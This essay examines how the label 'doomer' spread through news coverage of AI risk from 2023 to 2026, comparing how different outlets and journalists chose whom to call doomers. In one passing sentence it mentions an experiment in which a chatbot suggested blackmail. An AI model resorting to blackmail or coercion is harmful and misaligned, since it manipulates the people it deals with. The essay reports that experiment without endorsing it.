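Bloom's account of whom the word described was better supported. Nearly everyone who used it was talking about someone else, usually someone more pessimistic. The readers of 2022 wanted to avoid doomerism, Alexander said in his title that he was less of a doomer than others, and the Berkeley researchers used the word for views they associated with MIRI. One former MIRI researcher, who usually put the risk at about 80%, said they did not know what it meant for somebody to be a "doomer", although by the standards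 of anyone at Constellation they were probably a good example.

One of Bloom's readers said that people worried about AI did sometimes call themselves doomers, either to save characters on Twitter or to reclaim the word from someone who had just used it as an insult. *Open letter to doomers*, an undated LessWrong post, goes further and calls for more and better doomers. It tells them that they are too choosy about whom they talk to and should seek out anyone who agrees with them about AGI, however rude or unintelligent.

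## How "doomer" became a headline word in 2023

The earliest news headline found that uses "doomer" about AI dates from April 2023, within days of the newsletter that put "AI doomers" in quotation marks. By the end of November, Wired, The Atlantic, Fortune, TechCrunch and The Economist had all used "doomer" or "doomerism" in a headline or subheading, though they didn't all apply it to the same people. In at least one case, the word was missing from the article itself, and an editor had probably added it above the text.

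### A critic of the press

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* appeared in the week of 11 April, judging by the comments under it. Its author, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, had written a book on the backlash against technology companies, and she thought the press was now spreading panic about AI. She didn't much mind tabloid headlines like "Attack of the psycho chatbot", but it bothered her that the New York Times and Time had started publishing what she saw as the same scaremongering. Her examples were opinion pieces by outsiders: a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, and Yudkowsky's Time article about bombing a rogue data centre.

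Weiss-Blatt herself used "doomer" in the headline and throughout the text. She also quoted people who used it on Twitter, so the article shows the word passing from social media to a news site. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had called "rhetoric from AI doomers" dangerous and unethical. On 2 April Gary Marcus had asked whether he counted as a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy.

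Weiss-Blatt answered Marcus with a checklist. By this list, doomers make up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, don't bother with evidence, and have taken in too much science fiction. They also say that AI should be stopped, that only they and a chosen few can stop it, and that frightened people should therefore support them, preferably with money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore the costs of what they propose. Someone had to meet all seven to count as a doomer. Weiss-Blatt judged that Harris and Yudkowsky did and Marcus didn't.

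This is more a list of accusations than a definition, because nobody would agree that they had made up their scenarios or ignored the evidence. It also doesn't fit everyone in the article. Weiss-Blatt first discusses Sam Altman, whom she accuses of frightening people as a form of marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. But Altman was building AI as fast as he could and hadn't asked anyone to stop it. In the comments, readers added more names, including Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and Elon Musk. One reader objected that a recent interview with Bostrom was "hardly 'AI doomer'".

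### From Hinton to Andreessen

A month later, on 8 May, Wired published *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* (2023), a profile about how Hinton came to fear the technology he had helped to create. The headline doesn't sound hostile, and it fits the mild meaning of "doomer", since Hinton thought the danger was serious enough to warn people about.

Hinton doesn't fit the harsher meanings of "doomer" well. In the same Wired article, he denied ever saying that AI should be stopped. He didn't think stopping it was possible, and he wanted people to keep developing it because "it could do wonderful things", while putting equal effort into preventing bad consequences. That answer alone would disqualify him under Weiss-Blatt's checklist. Within four weeks, the word had been applied both to a man who wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centres and to Hinton, who wanted AI development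 to continue.

On 2 June, three days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, The Atlantic ran an article by Matteo Wong headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". The words "doomer" and "doomerism" don't appear in the article's text, and a copy that circulated elsewhere is headlined "Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR". Editors usually write headlines, so "doomerism" was probably an editor's summary of what Wong had called "doomsday prognostications".

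The people behind the "decoy" were mainly company heads such as Altman. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, told Wong that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Others made the familiar complaint that such talk distracted from harms regulators could already address. Wong acknowledged that some signatories seemed sincere, and quoted Yoshua Bengio saying that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it". The headline left out this qualification, so a reader who knew "doomer" as a name for people like Yudkowsky could easily have concluded that he was part of a public relations campaign for OpenAI.

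Four days later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of almost 7,000 words that used the word freely. Reporters repeated it when they covered what he had said. Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, kept "doomers" in quotation marks in Fortune's headline. Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'* did too, and relayed a CNBC report that quoted his phrase about a "wall of fear-mongering and doomerism". Even the newsletter Disconnect, which made fun of the essay, repeated his claim that some of his opponents were "paid to be doomers".

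In Gordon's account, one of the "doomer" myths Andreessen attacked was that AI could do serious social harm through hate speech and misinformation. Marcus had this worry, which has nothing to do with extinction, and Weiss-Blatt had exempted him from the label in April. By June, a Fortune reader could reasonably think the label included anyone who wanted a chatbot to refuse racist requests.

### The Munk Debate

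On 22 June four researchers debated the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat, in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. Munk Debates, the organiser, describes all four as "AI experts and pioneers" on its page *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

Searches turned up no press report of the debate that called anyone a doomer. The description of the debate as doomers against their opponents comes from *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from that summer. It called Bengio and Tegmark an "All Doomer" team but described the other team as a mixture. It called LeCun a "booster", who expected AI to do enormous good and saw its problems as ordinary engineering, and Mitchell a "realist", who doubted that AI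 could threaten humanity any time soon and worried more about jobs and disinformation. According to the post, LeCun and Mitchell had both seemed persuasive, but their arguments wouldn't fit together because the two had little in common except their opponents.

Commenters on the post thought even three groups were too few. One pointed out that people who take the risk of extinction seriously want very different things, from more research to a complete shutdown. The three groups also had no place for Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who said publicly that AI was dangerous while building it.

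Before the debate, the audience voted 67% to 33% in favour of the resolution, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, another LessWrong post. If agreeing with the resolution makes someone a doomer, two-thirds of the audience were already doomers. They had presumably bought tickets because the subject interested them, so the vote is weak evidence of what Canadians in general thought. But it's hard to see how a label for a fringe could be useful if it applied to two-thirds of an audience.

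In July the New York Times put "doomerism" in the headline of its profile of Anthropic.

### "Long overdue blowback"

In early November, the week after President Biden's executive order on AI, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. TheWrap, an entertainment news site, ran it for subscribers under the same headline. The piece capitalized "Doomers" like the name of a political party. It described them as critics who had become famous after ChatGPT's release by "claiming AI would soon kill us", and reported that several prominent researchers had begun to push back.

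That description is narrow, since few of the people in Scott Alexander's table thought AI would *soon* kill everyone. The evidence of the doomers' influence was much broader, including the letters calling for a pause, Barack Obama's worry that AI might hack the financial system, and Biden's order itself, any of which someone could support without expecting AI to kill everyone.

The subheading allows that the doomers might have reached their conclusions "in good faith" and says that other people were exploiting them, whereas The Atlantic's headline had presented doomerism itself as the deception. Both articles say that some powerful people benefited from fear of extinction.

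### "Doomers" and "boomers" at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helfrich noted in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* that the board hadn't elaborated. This complaint about honesty could have arisen from a quarrel over safety, but also from one over money, side projects or almost anything else a chief executive might conceal.

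Within two days, journalists were presenting Altman's dismissal as part of a larger conflict. On 19 November, Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, reported that Andreessen was furious at the AI "doomer" movement. Fortune's headline put "doomer" in quotation marks, attributing the word to Andreessen, but Lichtenberg used "the doomers" as his own term in the first line of the story, without quotation marks.

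The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) the same day, with the subheading "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". The article defined "doomers" as people who believe that AI, if left unchecked, poses an existential risk and who therefore want stricter regulation, and "boomers" as people who play down the danger and stress how much AI could speed up progress. After the first mention, The Economist dropped the quotation marks and used both as ordinary English words, and it described some companies as worried but "not as doomery".

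The article described the board's reasons as "unclear" and mentioned two rumours, one about Altman's side projects and one that he was expanding OpenAI's commercial products too quickly to be safe. It then called the events "the most dramatic manifestation yet" of the divide between doomers and boomers, but nobody could know this without knowing why the board had dismissed Altman.

Altman was also hard to cast as a boomer. He had signed the statement on extinction and asked Congress to regulate AI, so he fits The Economist's definition of a doomer rather well. The Economist said he seemed to sympathise with both groups. Weiss-Blatt had put him at the head of her gallery of doomers in April, but by November people were saying that doomers had forced him out of OpenAI.

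The Economist's second argument, which has aged better, was that each side's opinions suited its business. Companies that were ahead, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tended to keep their models private and support regulation. Companies trying to catch up tended to prefer lighter rules and open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify. The Economist conceded that Meta, a giant company on the open-source side, and Apple, which hardly mentioned AI, didn't fit neatly. But the commercial split can't explain why the board dismissed Altman, because both were on the same side of it.

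The rhyme also left out most of the people involved. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign unless Altman came back. Microsoft, which had put over $10 billion into the company, reportedly learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did. Beliefs about AI ending the world aren't needed to explain the employees' loyalty or Microsoft's annoyance.

Other writers took up the division into two camps almost at once. On 20 November TechCrunch published *Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors* (2023), in which "decels" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down. As Altman's return was becoming likely, Gina Helfrich wrote an article for the University of Edinburgh that put both camps' names in quotation marks in the headline but not in the text. In the university's longer version, she said that the British government seemed to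 be "in the thrall of the doomers", citing its AI safety summit that month and an article by Ian Hogarth, who led its AI taskforce.

Helfrich took neither side, pointing out that doomers and boomers both believed that artificial general intelligence was close, which she doubted. The writer Cory Doctorow made much the same complaint on 27 November. *The real AI fight* (Doctorow, 2023) said that effective accelerationists and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) were "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". Both critics thought the fight was a distraction, but they still described it in the usual terms, and Doctorow tagged his post "doomers".

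Later accounts stated the safety explanation more firmly. A column in the Mercatus Center's *The Fifth Wave* said that most of the board "evidently" thought Altman wasn't safety-minded enough. Early in 2024, Prospect said that the board had included thinkers who believed AI could destroy humanity, and that such people "are known as 'doomers'". The explanation had some basis, since some board members did have ties to effective altruism. But the evidence for it was mostly the directors' known opinions, and directors with strong opinions about AI can dismiss a chief executive for other reasons.

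In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review of Altman's firing. According to the summary, the old board fired him because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman was running the company again by then, so OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion. Still, it is closer to the board's original explanation than "doomers against boomers" is.

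### How common was it?

Research for this report found no published count of "doomer" in the news, whether from Google Trends, news archives or academic studies of AI coverage. The headlines above show that certain outlets had used the word by certain dates, but not how common it was or how fast its use grew.

Counting how often the press used "doomer" would not be very hard. Writers for The Conversation did a similar count for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". They collected every article containing either word from three large American newspapers between 1980 and 2023, removed those about religion and entertainment, and had 9,380 left. A search for "doomer" would need to exclude articles that use the word for climate change, peak oil or the 4chan cartoon.

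The nearest thing for AI is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of 5,846 articles that 18 news sites published before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used software that sorts language into "frames", standard kinds of situation such as giving a warning or being at risk. Different words can belong to the same frame, so this method detects a change of tone that a search for one word would miss. However, it can't show which words became popular within a frame.

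Warnings took up a much larger share of the coverage after ChatGPT. Mentions of dangerous situations also grew more than mentions of particular people or things at risk, and the researchers noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" with no explanation of what these were. "Doomer" is similarly vague about which danger the person has in mind. This may have made the word easier to use in 2023 than a few years earlier, though the study doesn't test that.

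Word counts exist for other terms. MarketingProfs summarises a report by the company Everypixel, which used ten years of data from a large collection of online newspapers and magazines. Use of "AI" rose steadily from 2016 and surged from late 2022 through 2023, and "AI safety" also became more common. "Doomer" very likely rose too, if only because there were many more articles about AI for it to appear in, so a rising count wouldn't prove that journalists had become more inclined to use the word.

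Wong's articles in The Atlantic do show a change. The body of the 2023 article didn't contain the word "doomer", but *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 21 August 2025) used "AI doomers" as an ordinary description in its text. Both articles covered the same subject, though one reporter can't represent the whole press.

### Why it suited headlines

None of these outlets seems to have explained why it chose the word, so the headlines are the only evidence of their reasons. The most obvious reason is length, since "doomer" has six letters and "person who thinks AI could cause human extinction" is too long for a headline. But length can't be the whole explanation, because editors had other short words. *AI Risks* (2023), an October essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, used "doomsayers", as did a Politico headline the following February.

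"Doomer" also names a person, so an editor can write stories about people: Hinton became one, Andreessen is attacking them, or they are getting blowback. A headline about the argument would have to say what the argument was. But the label turns a description of someone's position into a description of the person, who may hold several positions. A LessWrong user who had posted about the Munk Debate admitted this after commenters objected to the post's groupings, having since heard Mitchell, the "realist", acknowledge in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority than other problems.

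Finally, unlike "doomsayer", "doomer" has a rhyming opposite, "boomer". The 4chan cartoon's name had played on the same rhyme. The abstract of *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, still uses "doomer" and "boomer" for the two sides.

Dividing the AI debate into two camps excludes other groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) complained in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the press and social media exaggerated the conflict between people worried about extinction and people worried about the harm AI does now. Wong's article divided the debate in roughly this way. The Economist instead contrasted people worried about extinction with enthusiasts, which left out researchers like Bender. A study cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) found four narratives in news about AI. "Doomers and boomers" covers existential risk and effective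 accelerationism, but not immediate risks to society or a balance of risks.

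## How journalists choose whom to call a doomer

No news organisation seems to have published a rule on when its reporters may use "doomer", and the reporters who use it don't seem to have explained why. The nearest thing to a rule is Nirit Weiss-Blatt's checklist in Techdirt, but it excludes anyone who respects evidence, so it can't be what most reporters have in mind. The best way to work out how they decide is to compare the people they called doomers with those they left out.

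A reporter might call someone a doomer based on the probability that person gives for a catastrophe, the policy they want, whom they spend time with, or how frightened they sound. A reporter might also repeat a label that the person's critics already use. Reporters seem to have used different criteria in four long articles published between 2023 and 2025 in the New York Times, The New Yorker, The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review.

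### An anxious office

In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) described several weeks inside Anthropic, which then had 160 employees and was about to release its chatbot Claude 2. The article also ran as "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism" on the New York Times website and as "Existential Dread? It Comes Standard With the Product." in the print edition.

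"Doomerism" appears once in the article itself, in the second-to-last paragraph, and "doomer" doesn't appear. The employees quoted use neither word and talk about safety instead. The company called itself an "A.I. safety lab", and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that people who arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers became "concerned about A.I. safety" once they saw how fast the technology was improving. Some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who helped build the atomic bomb.

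Roose reported that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, rejected the effective altruism label, but did not report what anyone at the company thought of "doomerism". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei later told readers to avoid doomerism.

Anthropic seems to have received the "doomer" label because of the mood in its office. Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" there. He felt like a food writer who had come to review a fashionable restaurant and found that the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep because of worry about AI.

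Other tests would have given less clear answers. One employee put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade at 20%. That is enough for the mild meaning of "doomer", but Roose pointed out that it leaves an 80% chance that this won't happen. Ben Mann, one of the founders, said he was "not too concerned" and expected language models to do far more good than harm. Mann seemed out of place to Roose at first, but Roose later found that many others at the company had similar views. They worried obsessively about what would happen if nobody solved alignment in time, but thought people could solve it.

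A test based on policy would probably have excluded the company, because it was building the technology. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believed language models carried existential risk should stop making more advanced ones. Amodei gave three reasons for carrying on: researchers need powerful models to study how such models go wrong; some of the discoveries that make AI more dangerous also make it safer; and if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found the third argument the least convincing. All three are arguments for building more powerful AI, which a reader who had seen only the website's headline would hardly expect to find at the centre of "doomerism".

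When Roose finally used the word, he meant it as praise. He wondered whether the technology industry "could use a little more doomerism", and whether an earlier generation of founders might have prevented election interference, destructive algorithms and runaway extremism if they had worried this much. None of these harms would wipe out humanity, so doomerism in that paragraph means something like thinking hard about what could go wrong before releasing a product, rather than expecting the end of the world.

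### A scene in Berkeley

Eight months later The New Yorker published *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), an article about a community of worried researchers and their opponents. The online title used the older word "doomsayers", but the print version was called "Ok, Doomer", according to *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), a blog post that summarises the article. The print title is a play on "OK, boomer", a phrase young people use to dismiss their elders.

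According to the blog post, the article is about a "subculture" of AI researchers, most of them in Berkeley, California, who argue over whether AI will "elevate or exterminate humanity". The pessimists go by "AI safetyists" or "decelerationists", or, when they feel especially pessimistic, "AI doomers". Their opponents, the "techno-optimists" and "effective accelerationists", consider the pessimists' worry a kind of mass hysteria.

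Two tests seem to apply here. People get into the article by belonging to the scene, and those who are gloomy enough are called "doomers". The second test is unusual because it depends on a person's current mood, so a researcher could go from safetyist to doomer within days without changing any estimate. That probably matches how people talk about themselves, but it makes the word hard to use for sorting people into camps.

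People inside the scene first reacted to the article more favourably than its title might suggest. Covarrubias (2024), in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, a post on the EA Forum from the day the article came out, called it "surprisingly good" and found it honest, balanced and funny. Covarrubias thought the article took no position on AI safety but presented it favourably. The title also didn't deter the Center for AI Safety, whose director has often warned of extinction, from listing the article on its website under its original title. This may not mean much, since organisations collect press coverage of all kinds.

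Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, was less happy and published a response. According to Covarrubias, Crowley mostly objected to the article's focus on the people it interviewed rather than the ideas they were discussing. This has little to do with the word "doomer", but it is a fair objection to choosing people by their social circle. An article about a subculture has to describe its members and how they live, and a reader can finish it knowing a lot about them but little about why they think AI is dangerous.

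A membership test also misses people. Geoffrey Hinton worked for decades in Toronto and wasn't part of the Berkeley scene, yet Wired had already called him a doomer. And someone can go to the parties without being especially worried, just as Mann could work at Anthropic.

### Sounding the alarm for a living

Matteo Wong's August 2025 article in The Atlantic uses the label more directly than either of these. Wong names some of the people he means: Nate Soares, president of MIRI; Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

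The article opens with Soares, who doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't "expect the world to be around". Hendrycks similarly told Wong that by the time he could draw on a pension, he expected everything to be automated, "if we're around". Neither remark states a probability, and Hendrycks' is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive.

The two men clearly share an occupation. Wong introduces them as leaders of organisations "dedicated to preventing AI from wiping out humanity", who have warned of catastrophe repeatedly and "with rather dramatic flourish". So the test seems to be whether someone warns of extinction for a living, with some weight given to tone.

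Wong mentions Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15% without calling her a doomer, so for him an estimate alone isn't enough. He also recalls that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he treats their alarm mostly as good marketing and a way to influence regulation, and says they later moved on. He seems to reserve the label for people whose alarm he considers sincere. Weiss-Blatt also suspected Altman of marketing, but had counted him as a doomer anyway.

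The article also discusses Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who works on the harms that AI does now. Raji doubts the scenario of self-improving machines but thinks that today's failures could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow". Wong presents her as a non-doomer whose concerns are moving closer to the doomers'. He also objects to a broader use of the word. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had applied "doomer cult" to people who wanted regulation or feared job losses, and Wong remarks that the industry's boosters were starting to treat all their opponents as doomers.

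Wong was more careful there than most journalists are, but he was less careful when he wrote that the doomers were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". His evidence was Soares' remark that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. Soares had concluded from this that he should spend more of his time raising awareness, and he and Yudkowsky were about to publish a book. He had lost faith in technical safeguards, but he was still trying to prevent the disaster, which a fatalist in the sense familiar from climate politics wouldn't bother to do.

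The headline said the doomers were getting "doomier", but some of the article's evidence suggested otherwise. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, told Wong that they now expected superintelligence later than they had before.

Anyone who judges doomers by tone also needs an idea of how much worry is normal, and that can change quickly. In 2025, The Atlantic described the doomers as "more panicked", and Wong's article suggested that progress in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might already be reaching its limits. A year later the magazine published his article "It May Be Time to Panic About AI", which Holmes (2026) forwarded to a mailing list in *P(doom) rising*. The article dated the start of "the crisis" to September 2024, when OpenAI announced the first reasoning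 model.

### A belief, and the critics' word for it

In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published Garrison Lovely's article "The AI doomers feel undeterred" as part of a series on AI hype. Lovely spoke to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. He introduced the article to his newsletter subscribers in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), so he was evidently willing to use the word where he chose the headline himself.

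Of the four articles, Lovely's comes closest to defining the term. He opens with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer" and then describes doomers as a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts who believe that AI could become so capable that it is very bad for humanity. He adds that many of them would more likely describe themselves as "advocates for AI safety than as literal doomsayers". They argue that without more regulation, the industry could end up with systems it can't control.

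The main test here is a belief, which is fairly mild because "could" covers almost any probability above zero. Wanting regulation isn't enough by itself. Lovely puts researchers associated with "AI ethics" in a separate camp because they are sceptical about AGI, even though they also favour regulation.

Lovely also had a reason to use the critics' word, because he was asking his subjects to respond to their critics and say whether they felt defeated. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people after its release in August 2025, and Sacks had declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Lovely could hardly avoid saying who had called them doomers, but he also used "doomer" throughout as his own term, including in "the doomer crowd" and "the doomer mindset".

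The people he interviewed don't sound much alike. The heading above Hinton's interview calls him a Nobel laureate "who's not sure what's coming", which doesn't fit a doomer if the word means someone who expects disaster. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought it would matter a great deal if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Kokotajlo was angrier and called posts by Sacks and another White House adviser "deranged and/or dishonest".

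Some people called doomers objected that their critics had misunderstood their views. People who mock doomers often assume that doomers think AGI is about to arrive, and that a slow year for AI would therefore prove them wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the argument "isn't about imminence". He said that if an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in 2067, people wouldn't wait until 2066 to start work on it.

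Gary Marcus decides whom to call a doomer by how soon they expect AGI. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* criticises people whose talk of AGI in two or three years has, in his view, made AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. Marcus had asked on Twitter in 2023 whether he counted as a doomer, and here he answers that he is "not a 'doomer'", though he agrees with the doomers that society should prepare and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long. By his test Russell wouldn't be a doomer either, since Russell's case doesn't depend on AGI being close, and Toner's doesn't seem to depend on it much.

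### The same person under two names

A reporter can also use the word only when attributing it to people who mean it as an insult. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report that the Philadelphia Inquirer carried in April 2026, mostly calls its subjects "AI safety advocates". It puts "doomers" in quotation marks, as a word that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump use for their opponents.

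If journalists had chosen by tone, the subjects would easily have qualified as doomers. Jeffrey Ladish, who replied to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post in 2022, now runs the research organisation Palisade. He told an audience of online video makers that he says to strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Another speaker, Drew Spartz, described a video about an experiment in which a chatbot had suggested blackmail. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he could justify by a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The employees Roose wrote about in 2023, under a headline about doomerism, were far quieter.

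Ladish and Kokotajlo also appear in Lovely's article. In December 2025, one reporter counted Ladish among the doomers and quoted his relief that AGI seemed further away ("Thank God we have more time"). In April 2026, another reporter called him an AI safety advocate. As far as the two articles show, he hadn't become less worried in those four months, and the label changed because the reporters chose labels differently.

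The Washington Post's choice isn't entirely neutral either. Many people who fear extinction prefer "AI safety", and their opponents could reasonably object that the name makes them sound opposed to safety. Seemingly for this reason, the report also keeps some distance from that name, describing the fear of human extinction near the beginning as a cause "sometimes dubbed AI safety". It also says that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

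### Where the tests disagree

The table gives the test each of the four articles seems to have used. The tests are inferred from the articles and from what readers wrote about them, since none of the articles states a rule.

| Article | Who gets the word | What seems to earn it | What fits badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roose, 2023 | Anthropic's employees, as a group | Tone: dread in the office | Mann was "not too concerned" |
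| Marantz, 2024 | Pessimists in a Berkeley subculture | Social circle, then depth of pessimism | Worried people outside the scene, such as Hinton |
| Wong, 2025 | Soares, Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and others | Warning of extinction as a job, in a dramatic tone | "Fatalism", applied to people who campaign |
| Lovely, 2025 | 20 people in AI safety and governance | Belief that AI could be catastrophic; critics' earlier use | Many prefer "AI safety advocate" |

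Journalists don't seem to have relied mainly on a stated probability, the test that people in the field argue about most. Roose and Wong both mention figures, but Roose's comes from an anonymous employee and Wong's from Khan, whom Wong doesn't call a doomer. One practical reason is that many people won't give a number, so a reporter who insisted on one would have to leave them out or guess.

Journalists also apply the label to people with very different policy positions. Yudkowsky, whom Wong called a doomer, wants a worldwide ban on training powerful AI. Hinton, whom Wired and Lovely called one, told Wired that development should continue. Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world, and the New York Times put that company at the centre of doomerism.

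The press continued to associate Amodei with the word after he had warned people against it. *Alarmist Intelligence* (Prasannarajan, 2026) is a column in the Indian magazine Open, and the magazine's description of it for search engines says Amodei's warnings are fuelling "a new wave of doomerism". If a parliament voted on Yudkowsky's ban, these three men could easily give it three different pieces of advice, and a reader who knew only that all three had been called doomers could not guess what any of them would say.

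They do agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, so all three meet Lovely's test. But so do Altman, Hassabis, Khan and many of the researchers who answer surveys. A reporter who applied the test consistently would have to call Altman a doomer, and hardly anyone does. Reporters seem to start with everyone who holds this belief, then narrow the group by some other test, such as sincerity, occupation or mood, without saying so.

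Lovely, Wong and Marantz would each classify Ruth, the engineer who puts the risk at 10% and took a pay cut to work on it, differently. Lovely would call her a doomer because she thinks AI could be catastrophic. Wong might not, unless she also gave speeches about the risk. Marantz's test would depend on whether she had moved to Berkeley and on her mood. A reporter who judged by mood might not notice her worry if she was cheerful.

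### Whether an article can correct its headline

Journalists could defend the word on the grounds that readers already know it, since by late 2025 it had appeared in headlines for more than two years. A headline only has to identify the subject, and the article can then explain who these people are and what they would rather call themselves. Nobody in these articles made up the word, and leaving it out would hide the fact that people use it.

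This defence is strongest for Lovely, who gives his definition and his subjects' preferred name in one paragraph, within a few sentences of the first "doomer". He then lets them speak for themselves at length, which also helps. But if everyone already knew what the word meant, Lovely wouldn't have needed to define it. And readers who know it from climate politics or 4chan are more likely to misunderstand it.

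The defence is weaker for Roose's article. Roose never says whether the staff would accept the word in the headline. The details that qualify it, Mann's calm and the 80% chance of survival, come near the end of a very long piece. A reader who stopped halfway would have read about the sleepless employee but not about Mann.

Some readers may also see only an excerpt of an article. In August 2025 a member of the political forum Democratic Underground posted the headline, standfirst and opening paragraphs of Wong's article, with links to the full text. The excerpt included the sentence about fatalism but ended well before the article discussed researchers who had pushed back their forecasts, or Wong's complaint that Sacks and others were applying "doomer" too broadly. One member replied that "they" should perhaps be "more panicked" about the AI bubble bursting, repeating two words from the standfirst.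 Other replies were about cutting off an AI's electricity and water. Twelve replies on one forum can't show how readers in general behave, but anyone who read only the excerpt missed the parts of the article that would have corrected it.

Headlines can also change what the word refers to. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) seems to be about an outlook, but the description underneath is about "the potential for apocalypse" itself. The headline uses one word for both the danger and the people who warn of it. Investors could be relaxed about superintelligence but still worry a lot about doomerism, for example if they thought it would lead to strict regulation.

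Some publications may use the word "doomer" more for search engines than for its meaning. Open's search keywords for its column on Amodei include "AI doomerism". The Inquirer's headline avoids the word, but the page's web address contains "doomer influencers". Someone at each publication probably expected readers to search for the word. If so, readers may know the word well enough to search for it without knowing what the reporter means by it.

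People who think the fear of AI is overblown also complain about headlines. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the press filled up with doomsday scenarios, and recalls a June 2023 Time magazine cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. A dismissive label like "doomer" doesn't make up for an alarming cover, though to these critics its scepticism might seem to restore some balance. The label implies that only a certain type of person is frightened and, like the cover, gives readers none of the argument.

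The Washington Post did not use the word "doomer" in its headline, "Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity." That headline is only three words longer than the one the New York Times website gave Roose. It describes what the people do and leaves open whether they are right and whether they have lost hope. It is also less funny, and an editor might reasonably think fewer people would click on it.

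An editor can check whether "doomer" is a fair description by considering the equivalent word for the other side. In 2023 a Twitter user who had heard of people being called "AI Risk Deniers" couldn't find an example. By September 2026 the phrase had appeared in a headline, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), in The Nation, a left-wing opinion magazine, which told readers in the standfirst to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". That is normal in an opinion magazine, but an editor would probably object if a news reporter introduced Yann LeCun as "the prominent AI risk denier", because "denier" implies that LeCun is wrong before he has said anything. Introducing Eliezer Yudkowsky as "the prominent AI doomer" has much the same effect, and reporters have been able to do it without quotation marks.

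## The case against the word made by people it is applied to

Ruben Bloom made probably the most careful case against the word "doomer" in a July 2023 LessWrong post. He argued that it turns a belief into an identity, that outsiders chose it, and that people mean different things by it. Others complain that critics use the word to attack views hardly anyone holds. Dario Amodei has objected more angrily than most, though he also uses the word for people more worried than he is.

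### A belief or an identity

Bloom started from "Keep Your Identity Small", an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham concluded that arguments about politics and religion are so useless because people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity.

Bloom feared that this would happen to AI. Someone may believe, given the evidence so far, that AI will probably kill everyone, and new evidence can change that belief. Bloom argued that the word "doomer" turns the belief into membership of a group. It also creates an opposing group of non-doomers, and he had recently started to hear "foomer" as well. He expected people to talk about each other instead of the arguments, because a person is easier to dismiss than an argument. He also expected them to find it harder to change their minds, since nobody likes to be the odd one out among friends. Bloom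 admitted that numbers can have a similar effect. He had sometimes reacted with surprise when someone gave an unexpected p(doom), and he regretted the pressure this put on them.

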